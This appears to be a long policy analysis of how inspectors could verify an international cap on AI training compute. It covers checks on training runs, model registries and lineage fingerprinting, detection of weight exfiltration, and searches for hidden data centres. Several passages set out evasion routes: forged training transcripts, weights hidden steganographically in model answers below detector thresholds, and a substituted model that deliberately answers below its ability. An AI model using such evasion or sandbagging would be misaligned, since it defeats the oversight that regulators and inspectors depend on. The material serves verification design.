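Inspectors only need to repeat a sample of the segments between checkpoints. If a run has 1,000 segments and 50 are false, repeating 45 at random gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false segment and uses 4.5 percent of the original compute. If only one segment is false, repeating 45 gives a 4.5 percent chance of finding it.

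Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to stop a thief from using only a little compute to claim someone else's model. Shavit's task is harder because a developer hiding a violation knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original training. Researchers had already found ways to fool the original method, and Shavit expected that a method both efficient and hard to fool would take a long time to develop. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for deceptive code and data among the open problems.

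In one simple forgery, a developer claims that the finished weights are the random ones it started from and that no training took place. In another, it reports one run of 10^26 FLOP as ten runs of 10^25, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known program generates from a short seed. Inspectors could then regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the developer's. They could do this for an old run if the developer had kept the seed and the first checkpoint. Without these, inspectors can't easily rule out that the run began from an older, undeclared model.

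Repeating old runs also raises practical problems. An accurate repeat needs both the weights and the optimiser state, which is a set of extra numbers that the training program keeps for each weight. With a common optimiser, these can bring a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to about ten, so 100 checkpoints fill a petabyte. Many developers will have kept only a few, which leaves long segments to repeat. If a run of 10^25 FLOP has just 18 segments, repeating one takes nearly 400,000 H100-hours.

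Repeating the training also requires the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart call this the major downside of the approach because code is particularly sensitive. Under Shavit's proposal, the developer would at first give inspectors only hashes of its files, and would later load the files themselves onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The cluster would report only whether the files matched the hashes and passed the tests. A regulator could order a company to cooperate, but rival states would first have to agree on hardware that neither could have tampered with.

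### Proof-of-training-data

Repeating segments is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a developer convinces an inspector of what data produced a set of weights. Their main test depends on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this with

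$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where $d$ is a piece of training text, $W$ is a checkpoint, and loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. In a genuine run, $M$ jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$ and then slowly declines. An inspector can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows fresh memories of the data that the developer says came just before it. This only requires running the model, which is cheaper than training it.

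Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They then faked transcripts in several ways:

- They joined the start of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier data.
- They filled in invented checkpoints between two real ones to disguise such a jump. The invented checkpoints failed the memory test.
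- They skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data. The test consistently distinguished these runs from honest ones.
- They added undeclared data to one segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind or 5 percent of another kind. The memory test missed this, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the training exposed the difference.

Testing 1 percent of the data in each segment and checking the data order together used about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. Repeating suspicious segments would take additional compute.

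The failure to detect added data matters most for a cap, because every undeclared token adds undeclared FLOP. An inspector can only test whether a model has memorized text that the developer has handed over. But to hide half of a run's compute this way, a developer would have to add data to many segments or a lot to a few. Repeating a modest sample of segments or looking for unusual changes in the weights should catch either. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that a developer might disguise large changes in the weights by misreporting its settings.

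The memory test also worked on Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI had already trained and published along with the exact order of the training data. Choi and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 1 billion weights and found a clearer pattern in the larger ones. This is good evidence that inspectors could use the test on old runs, provided the developer had kept checkpoints and a record of the data order.

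Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, though, and the pattern weakened towards the end of training. The full procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance. Developers have trained recent models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so the most recent runs may be among the hardest to check.

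When a developer has kept too few checkpoints, Choi and colleagues suggest asking it to repeat a segment of the training run on its own chips and save more checkpoints. Inspectors would test the new checkpoints in the same way, dividing the segment further until each part was small enough for the inspectors to repeat. This could help with old runs because it replaces missing checkpoints, although nobody seems to have tried it at scale.

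### What the developer has to record during the run

The memory test and the repeated segments show whether a transcript fits the model, but a different transcript might fit it equally well. With enough time, a developer might construct false data or rearrange real data so that training appears to produce a model the developer already has.

Choi and colleagues guard against forged training data by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger who changes even one character gets different starting weights and a completely different order. The developer has to choose the seed this way before training starts, so inspectors don't have this protection for older runs that used ordinary seeds.

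Shavit's proposal has a similar limit. Special software on the chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. The developer would then have to account for each hash with a training transcript, which would tie the transcript to particular chips on particular days. Chips that ran ordinary software in 2024 saved no such hashes, so even an accurate transcript from that year could leave open which chips were used.

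Newer methods are more reliable, but they also have to be in place when the run starts. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every calculation in OPEN-1B, so that anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. Because the numbers should match exactly, a verifier needs no tolerance and can detect even a tiny change. Fixing the order made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same 48 chips. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need some 35 million H100-hours instead of 7 million, which few developers would accept voluntarily.

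In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the computation needed to check a training run by recording a short fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeating a random 1 percent of the updates. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a 2-billion-weight model, training took at most 19 percent longer. The method almost always detected data that had been added, removed or replaced in amounts that earlier research had found large enough to corrupt a model. A comparison with the 2023 memory test confirmed that the older test can't reliably detect added data.

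Their practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer can't copy or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for most companies, but an agreement between rival states shouldn't depend on it.

| Method | What the developer must have kept or done | Use on an old run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | Model size, token count and chip-hours | Yes |
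| Repeating segments | Checkpoints, ordered data, code and settings | Yes, if these survive |
| Memory test | Checkpoints and ordered data | Yes, if these survive |
| Seed calculated from the data | Chosen the seed before training | No |
| Hashes saved by the chips | Run special software on them | No |
| Fingerprint of every update | Recorded it during training | No |
| Exact repetition of every step | Used repeatable software throughout | No |

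An agreement can stop developers from deleting the training records that survive, though it can't recreate missing ones. As with the list of chips, the duty to preserve checkpoints, data order, code and logs should date from the day governments announce negotiations. Developers could immediately deposit hashes of these files with an outside body, because hashes are small and reveal no secrets. The hashes would expose any later changes to the files, but they wouldn't prove that the files were genuine when hashed.

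### Models older than the EU's rules

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, so they did not require a developer that finished a run before then to document its compute at the time. Erben and colleagues would like developers to supply logs of chip use for the whole training period, the utilisation achieved, and the hardware specifications. For runs with 100,000 chips, where something fails about every half hour, they would accept averages instead of a log for each chip.

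A developer that has lost its chip logs can still estimate compute from the number of weights and tokens. The Act also allows some approximation, since it calls for a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow a margin of error for compute too, because even complete records give only an approximate figure.

Estimates of past compute matter again when someone resumes training an old model. Erben and colleagues argue that a developer should notify the Commission once it is reasonably certain that the original and new training together will exceed the threshold, even if another company did the original training. Suppose a developer estimates that an old model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of two. If it adds 2 × 10^24, the total is between 5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, so it may or may not exceed 10^25. For a cap,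 the safest rule would be to use the upper end of the range unless the developer can support a lower figure, which would also give developers a reason to keep good records.

Erben and colleagues also point out that if regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, many older models would suddenly exceed it. They say the law might then need to exempt models developed before a certain date. This makes sense for a law about the most advanced models, but in an agreement that caps training, it would leave out old models that a party could secretly train further.

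### Runs that nobody declared

Most of the methods so far start from a run that the developer has declared. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest first identifying who had enough computing power. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could map large clusters from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Companies would not have had to report a cluster one tenth that size, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

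These methods produce a list of organisations that could have trained a large model. The EU then needs to know whether any of them has put an undeclared model on the European market. Customers and competitors might notice such a model. Inspectors enforcing a cap would also have to find models that a developer trained but never released.

Transcripts of declared runs don't help much in detecting undeclared ones. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts voluntarily, but accepts that this would not prove they "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models". *SciCheck* (2026) describes a newer system with the same limit. Developers post a complete plan before the run they want certified, and a second party trains independently from the same plan. Developers can experiment freely beforehand without recording anything, so the system certifies the posted run but doesn't examine the chips'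 other work.

Inspectors could try to rule out undeclared runs by accounting for all past chip-hours. If the developer with 40,000 declared H100s had owned them all for the past year, the chips could have supplied about 350 million chip-hours, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Even if inspectors could use the logs to account for 98 percent of those hours, the other 2 percent would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Few developers are likely to have such complete logs, since developers have little reason to keep records of crashed jobs and small experiments. A dishonest developer could also relabel the hours of a hidden run as customer traffic. Inspectors might therefore confirm all eleven declared runs and still be unable to tell whether the developer had trained a twelfth model.

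## Finding or neutralising model weights that were not declared

If the developer did train a twelfth model, its weights may still exist on a drive that inspectors have never seen. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about one terabyte.

Inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count chips. A developer keeps a copy on every group of servers that runs the model, and its storage system may automatically make more in case a disk fails. The total can change from hour to hour, so even an honest developer may not know it. Searching the disks is unlikely to help, because an encrypted model, like any other encrypted file, looks like random data.

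Hiding a model is also much easier than using one in secret, because a stored drive needs no power or staff, while a running model needs chips. Similarly, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think it extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a fact, but comparatively easy to account for all cutting-edge AI hardware. Inspectors can therefore probably achieve more by checking declared models and making hidden ones hard to use than by searching for the files.

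### A register of declared models

Harack and colleagues describe a model registry, a database with an entry for each model. The entry could include a fingerprint of the model, its creator, any test results, and the total training compute, including the compute for any earlier models used to build it. Verifying a cumulative cap requires this total.

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so inspectors who have the registered file's hash can later confirm that a file is the registered one. Hashes can also reveal later edits to old training logs.

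If someone changes one weight out of a trillion by the smallest possible amount, about half the bits in a hash of the model's weights change, although the model behaves as before. Saving the weights in another number format or training for another minute has the same effect on the hash. A hash can therefore help a party show that its model is on the register, but it can't help inspectors recognise a disguised copy.

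To recognise altered copies, inspectors need information about the weights. The developer could deposit a complete reference copy, encrypted and sealed, which inspectors would open only for agreed tests. A much smaller deposit might be enough for some of these tests. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples weights at fixed positions and adds statistics about each layer. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes and produces a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes. Slightly altered weights give a similar fingerprint. The tool's sampling positions are public, so a developer could try to disguise just those weights. Inspectors would do better to choose their own positions and keep them secret.

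### Matching the running model to the register

A developer could register one model and run a stronger, hidden one on the same chips. Ordinary tests of the model's answers might not expose this. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes an experiment in which an older model with 7 billion weights replaced a model with 8 billion and another with 20 billion. Standard tests accepted every answer both before and after the switch. They did reveal a switch to a model with only 1.5 billion weights, because the score fell to 25 percent. Probes designed to identify models picked the right one of three 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A stronger hidden model might be harder to catch than these substitutes, since its operator could instruct it to answer no better than the registered one.

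Inspectors can learn more by rerunning the model. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and software then picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. With the registered weights, the prompt and the seed, inspectors can repeat this on a machine they trust and compare the tokens. The tokens won't match perfectly, because of the same rounding differences that arise when inspectors repeat training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites such a test that needed only 300 tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights rounded to four bits. Cryptographic proofs could make the trusted machine unnecessary, but for models the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

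Harack and colleagues suggest a timed challenge. Inspectors send a chip a random problem that it can solve only if the registered model is already in its memory, and allow about 50 milliseconds for the answer. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a chip running something else would answer too late. Inspectors would challenge all the declared chips at once so that none could answer for another. The problem must be hard to shortcut but easy enough not to interrupt normal work, and nobody has yet designed one that is suitable.

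| Check | What a match shows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is exactly the registered one | The chips are running a different file |
| Ordinary tests of answers | The model performs about as well as the registered one | It is a different model |
| Replay with the same seed | The checked answers are consistent with the registered model | Another model wrote the unchecked answers |
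| Timed challenge | The registered model was in memory at that moment | The chips ran another model between challenges |

All four checks start from a declared model or chip, so they would miss an undeclared model stored on an offline drive.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

An undeclared model may become detectable when its owner trains it further and presents the result as new. Training changes the weights gradually, so the new model retains traces of the old one.

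One test for whether one model descends from another compares the order of their units. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units, and random numbers at the start of training determine which unit ends up doing what. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special relation to unit 17 in a model trained separately, but the two usually correspond if one model descends from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the matched units have the same positions, and calculates the exact probability that two unrelated models would line up so well by chance.

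Other tests need only the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same $T$ random prompts and calculate how often they choose the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts with the same next token}}{T}$$

They then check whether the new model agrees more often with the suspected parent than with several unrelated models. Suppose it agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 480. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap, so the new model is probably a descendant. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses specially constructed prompts instead of random ones.

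| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 210 pairs | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | 13 descendants and 107 unrelated pairs | Found all 13 parents, with no false matches |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | Found 80 to 90% of descendants; 5 to 10% of reported matches were wrong |
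| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Queries to the models | Descendants of two models with 7 and 8 billion weights | Found about 88 to 98%, with at most 0.6% false positives |

The perfect scores come from small samples. At 95 percent confidence, 13 successes in 13 attempts are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 79 percent, and no errors in 107 pairs with a true error rate as high as 2.8 percent. Nearly all the models were also far smaller than those a cap would cover.

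Ordinary further training does little to hide a model's parent from tests that use the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as in the original training. Tests that use only a model's answers are more fragile. Nikolić and colleagues report that heavy further training can erase the similarities they measure, and they did not try to counter developers who deliberately disguise a model.

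A developer can also defeat the exact test based on weights by shuffling the units in a layer, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that undoes the shuffling first. It gave almost certain matches for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error. Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that aggressive pruning defeats fingerprints taken directly from the weights but barely changes one based on the network's attention, the part that relates words to one another.

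No test of the weights can detect distillation, because the second model starts from its own random weights and learns from the first model's answers. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent. A violator could therefore use a hidden model to generate training data for a declared one, and inspectors would find nothing suspicious in the declared model's weights.

### When inspectors have no copy of the parent

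To test a new model against a suspected parent, inspectors need access to the parent, which they don't have if it is hidden. The tool from Bin Adil and Aamir, for example, compares models with a database of 37 known ones. A descendant of an undeclared model would match none of them, just like a model trained from scratch.

Inspectors can look for a hidden parent model by comparing a developer's new models with one another. If the developer says it trained two models independently but both descend from the same hidden parent, the test by Zhu and colleagues should show that they are related. Inspectors would have to set a high standard of proof, because 100 models make 4,950 pairs. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand for each pair, they would make about five false accusations. A rate of one in 500,000 would reduce the chance of any false accusation to about 1 percent.

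Inspectors can also check a model's declared starting weights, even if the developer has kept no early checkpoint. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a network favours certain tokens even before training, that these preferences depend on the seed, and that they remain detectable throughout training. Given the seed, inspectors could work out the original preferences and look for them in the finished model. If the preferences are missing, the developer's account of the model's origin is false.

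A developer could pass this test by declaring the seed of the hidden parent. Inspectors can prevent that in new runs by supplying the seed themselves just before training begins, since no older model could have started from it. This rule seems easy to apply and useful for any agreement, provided the preferences survive the training of very large models, but it wouldn't detect distillation.

Even a clear match can lead to a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the comparison. The parties to an agreement should therefore choose the test, the comparison models and the threshold before anyone has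 a result to defend.

### Deletion, sealed storage and licensed use

Once inspectors find an undeclared model, or its owner admits to having it, the obvious demand is deletion. Inspectors can verify deletion on a single device.

Inspectors can use a proof of secure erasure to check that a drive no longer holds model weights. They disconnect the drive from everything else and fill it completely with random data, which can't be compressed. They then ask for randomly chosen blocks. If a file is still hidden on the drive, at least that file's size in random data must be missing. The chance of detecting the file follows the same formula as in sampling listed chips. A one-terabyte model takes up a tenth of a 10-terabyte drive, so 44 requests give a 99 percent chance of detecting it. Filling the drive takes about 11 hours at 250 megabytes per second.

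A proof of secure erasure depends on knowing the drive's real capacity. Many solid-state drives have spare capacity that is hidden from the user. If it amounts to 7 percent, a 10-terabyte drive could have 700 gigabytes of hidden space, enough for a trillion-weight model at five bits per weight. Drives are cheap, so shredding them is usually simpler. Secure erasure is more useful for expensive equipment that the owner wants to keep, such as AI servers.

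Neither method shows anything about copies on other devices, since inspectors can't run the procedure on a drive they don't know about.

Sealed storage under joint custody is an alternative. The developer encrypts the model, and the developer and the inspectors each hold half of the key, so neither can decrypt it alone. Both put seals on the container, and inspectors visit to check that the seals are intact. Another option is to let the developer keep using the model under licence, on listed chips and for approved purposes.

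| | Deletion | Sealed storage | Licensed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can confirm | The model is gone from the devices they checked | The sealed copy is still there and unopened | The declared copy runs on listed chips |
| Can the developer use the model again? | Only from a hidden copy | Yes, if both sides agree | Yes, within the licence |
| Reference for descent tests | Only if someone kept a fingerprint | Yes | Yes |
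| Developer's reason to hide the model | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Can hidden copies exist elsewhere? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these options excludes hidden copies, so the choice depends mainly on the other rows. Deletion removes the best reference for recognising the model's descendants, and a developer that expects to lose a valuable model has good reason not to declare it. Licensed use is therefore probably the best default, with sealed storage for models too dangerous to run. Deletion makes sense when the risk that someone steals the sealed copy outweighs its value as evidence. Even then, inspectors should first take a fingerprint of the model and test that it works.

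Hardware could eventually enforce the licences. Harack and colleagues describe chips that would run at full power only with a signed licence for a particular model. They also outline a device that encrypts its model with a key derived from its own casing, so opening the case would destroy the key. They call this idea speculative and doubt the casing would survive normal wear. Until such hardware exists, enforcement depends on cameras, visits and logs at a few data centres.

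### Stopping weights from leaving a site

Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep a model's weights inside one highly secure data centre and monitor that data centre closely. Inspectors could limit how much data leaves the building. Harack and colleagues mention a limit of about one megabit per second for each group of a few dozen chips, though they discuss it as a way to stop distant chips from training together. At that speed, one group would take 93 days to send out a one-terabyte model. But 1,000 groups at the same site could each send a thousandth of the model and finish in just over two hours, so inspectors also need a limit for the whole site.

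Any site that serves customers has to send out a lot of text. A data centre that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends roughly 350 gigabytes a day. If nobody checked the text, it could be used to smuggle out the model's weights in three days.

Someone who controls the server could hide model weights in answers that read normally. Often several next tokens are plausible, and the sender can choose between them to encode data, for example by picking one word for a 0 and another for a 1. Rinberg and colleagues detect this by replaying answers with the original random seed and looking for tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. For a model with 30 billion weights, they estimate that their method limits hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At a terabyte of traffic a day, a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days to leak instead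 of one. The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as under 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives it as 0.01 percent.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applied that method to long streams of answers and found that false alarms were a serious problem. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the method did so in at least 98 percent of honest streams of 250 answers, and in none of the streams from an attacker who didn't know the seeds.

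Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer:

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(1+\lambda_j(A_j-q)\bigr)$$

$A_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to have caused, and 0 otherwise. The number $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest servers produce such mismatches, and $\lambda_j$ sets how strongly each answer counts. On an honest server the score doesn't tend to grow, so it has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, the level that triggers an alarm. Allowing for errors in estimating $q$ raises this limit to 1 percent. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for a suspicious mismatch.

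The method caught every stream from attackers who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seeds could confine their changes to places where rounding errors were common. They hid about 0.03 bits per token in the output of a 30-billion-weight model without triggering an alarm in 250 answers. On a similar-sized model with fewer honest mismatches, the method caught a slightly slower leak every time.

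Both papers mainly consider an intruder who steals a model from its owner. Under an agreement, the suspect may be the owner, who can know the seeds, so the results for informed attackers apply. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) would still take about 2.7 × 10^14 tokens. A thousand H100s producing 50,000 tokens per second in total would need about 170 years, and 100,000 H100s would need about 20 months. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore think limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of whole models enough, but could not protect small secrets. An owner is more likely to send someone out of the building with a drive, so searches at the exits matter at least as much as checks of the text.

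Limits on transferring model weights only prevent transfers after the limits take effect. If the developer copied its twelfth model to another country in 2025, inspectors who seal the data centre in 2027 can stop more copies from leaving, but they can't recover the one already abroad.

### Controlling the chips that could run a hidden model

If inspectors can't find copies of undeclared weights, they can still try to deny the owner the chips needed to use them. This is the main fallback when the baseline is incomplete, and it works best against further training, which can take thousands of chips. Running many copies of a model also takes a large installation, which inspectors can look for.

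Running only a few copies takes much less hardware. Rounding a trillion weights to four bits each cuts the minimum from 13 H100s to seven. The owner may not need AI chips at all. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token might use only 30 billion of the trillion weights, or 15 gigabytes at four bits. An ordinary server that reads 400 gigabytes per second from its memory could produce up to about 27 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. Companies own huge numbers of such servers, and no chip register would include them.

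Smaller models are even harder to control. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight and runs on a good laptop. Small models are less capable than large ones of the same generation, but distillation can transfer some of a retained model's ability to a small one, and better training methods keep making small models more capable.

The risk from a hidden model depends on what it could be used for. Controlling chips can stop a violator from running thousands of copies of a retained model as a workforce, or from doing the many experiments needed to build a stronger one. It does little to stop someone who needs a few hundred pages of advice on making a weapon, because one slow server could generate them in a day.

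Once a developer has openly released a model's weights, sealing or deleting the original is pointless because anyone may have a copy. Inspectors also have the weights, however, so they can test whether a new model descends from the released one. Negotiators should assume that every party already has the strongest open model, and work out how many hidden chips would matter on that basis. Licences for using the model can still bind companies that run it on declared chips, but they won't control private copies.

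Misusing a retained model takes fewer chips as software improves. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impractical to indefinitely prevent the spread of any particular AI capability. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire those capabilities. If a retained model can find weaknesses in software, controlling large stocks of chips might give companies a few years to repair their systems before the model's owner could use it widely.

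## Reinforced inspection and the search for undeclared sites

Routine visits cover only the sites on the opening declaration. To find the undeclared third site that the developer's subsidiary rents, inspectors need outside evidence and reinforced inspection, which is access beyond routine visits. An agreement grants this access because inspectors can't rely on the declaration.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. But the proposals focus more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

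### Rights that routine inspection lacks

No AI agreement defines these rights yet. One could do so along these lines:

| Right | What triggers it | Who may refuse | How to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | Random selection, or readings that contradict the declaration | Nobody, apart from short delays for safety | The owner covers screens and labels |
| Access to undeclared places | A specific lead, such as an unexplained power line | A company can go to court; a state can keep the gate shut | Inspectors measure power and cooling before asking to enter |
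| Building-plan checks | Any new or altered data centre, and old ones with a doubtful declaration | The owner, but the site then stays out of the baseline | The plans stay in the building |
| Supplier records | A gap in the chip balance | Suppliers in countries outside the agreement | Inspectors see only the items that don't match |
| Interviews | Selection by job, or contradictions in the records | The employee, but not the employer | Both sides agree on the topics beforehand |
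| Longer retention of evidence | The announcement of negotiations | Nobody | The owner keeps the files and inspectors keep hashes |

The trigger for entering undeclared sites is the hardest to set. If the standard of evidence is too high, inspectors have to know what is in a building before they can look inside. If it is too low, a government could use inspections to harass a rival's companies or look around its military bases. A quota might help. For example, each side could make ten visits a year without giving a reason, but would need evidence for any more.

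A regulator can enforce access through the courts, but the IAEA couldn't make North Korea accept a special inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a party has broken the rules if it won't cooperate, and treating the refusal as a violation in itself.

How much notice inspectors can safely give depends on what the owner might remove. A hidden stock of 32,000 H100s would fill 4,000 eight-chip servers. Moving them overnight would take a fleet of trucks, and the racks, cooling units and power cables would stay behind. The 24 hours' notice in the nuclear Additional Protocol is probably short enough for a site like that, but it is far too long for model weights, which someone could copy to a drive and carry out.

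Inspectors can check building plans to look for hidden rooms at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors visit plants during construction to make sure the owner isn't adding secret rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. In an existing building, inspectors can compare the rooms with the plans and trace the power cables. They have to do this from inside because outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating a data centre's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment. These estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore use 140, and the extra 40 megawatts could run tens of thousands of H100s.

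Managed access lets the owner limit what inspectors see, as long as the inspectors can still answer an agreed question. For an undeclared building, the question might be whether it holds more than 3,000 AI chips. An H100 and its share of the server use roughly a kilowatt, so a building with a 300-kilowatt supply can't run that many. Inspectors could measure the supply cable, check for generators and hidden cables, and leave without entering any offices. If the cable could carry 10 megawatts, they would have to go in, but they could count the servers without connecting anything to them.

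The same principle applies to measuring devices at known sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and that owners check a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

### What random checks can show

The formula for sampling listed chips, $1-(1-f)^n$, works for any item on a declaration, with $f$ as the fraction of false items and $n$ as the number of random checks. If 1 percent of the items are false and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding one, they need

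$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

They therefore need 299 checks. The number hardly depends on the length of the list, so 299 checks are enough for 40,000 chips or for 4 million. A short list needs slightly fewer because inspectors don't check the same item twice. With 1,000 items of which ten are false, about 258 checks are enough.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false item. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks. They also have to choose which items to check after the declaration is final and keep the choice secret until they arrive, or the operator could fix those items before the inspection.

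These checks test whether the declaration is correct, but they cannot detect sites missing from it. Sampling at random from another list, such as all the large buildings in a country, would hardly help. If one building on a list of 100,000 contains a hidden data centre, 299 random visits have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would have to visit 95,000 buildings. They need evidence about where to look, starting with the companies and shipments behind any gap in the chip balance.

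### Satellite and infrared images

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Infrared images can show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. They doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

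Public surveys give some idea of how much such a search can find. Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database lists 96 sites, ranging from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

A government could do better, since Epoch works mostly from public sources and concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. But most of these owners had little reason to hide, and Epoch often learns about a site from the news before looking for it in images. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after *The New York Times* had reported that Amazon was building in the area. Inspectors looking for a secret site would have no such report to start from. The 46 percent therefore gives little support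 to *Plan A*'s assumption that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of each other's chips.

Smaller sites are harder to spot. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

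Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10 megawatts on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to fix the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure relies on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

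The limit could also be too optimistic for some large sites. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. A deliberately hidden site could be even larger, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

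These limits affect which caps are enforceable. If the search takes 90 days, the hidden stock that matters under a cap of 10^26 FLOP is 32,000 H100s, which would use about 32 megawatts. Satellite images have a reasonable chance of revealing a site that size if the owner hasn't disguised it. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the stock that matters is 3,200 H100s, which is in the range where Clymer's program failed. Splitting a stock across many small buildings also makes it hard to find, since each building then looks ordinary.

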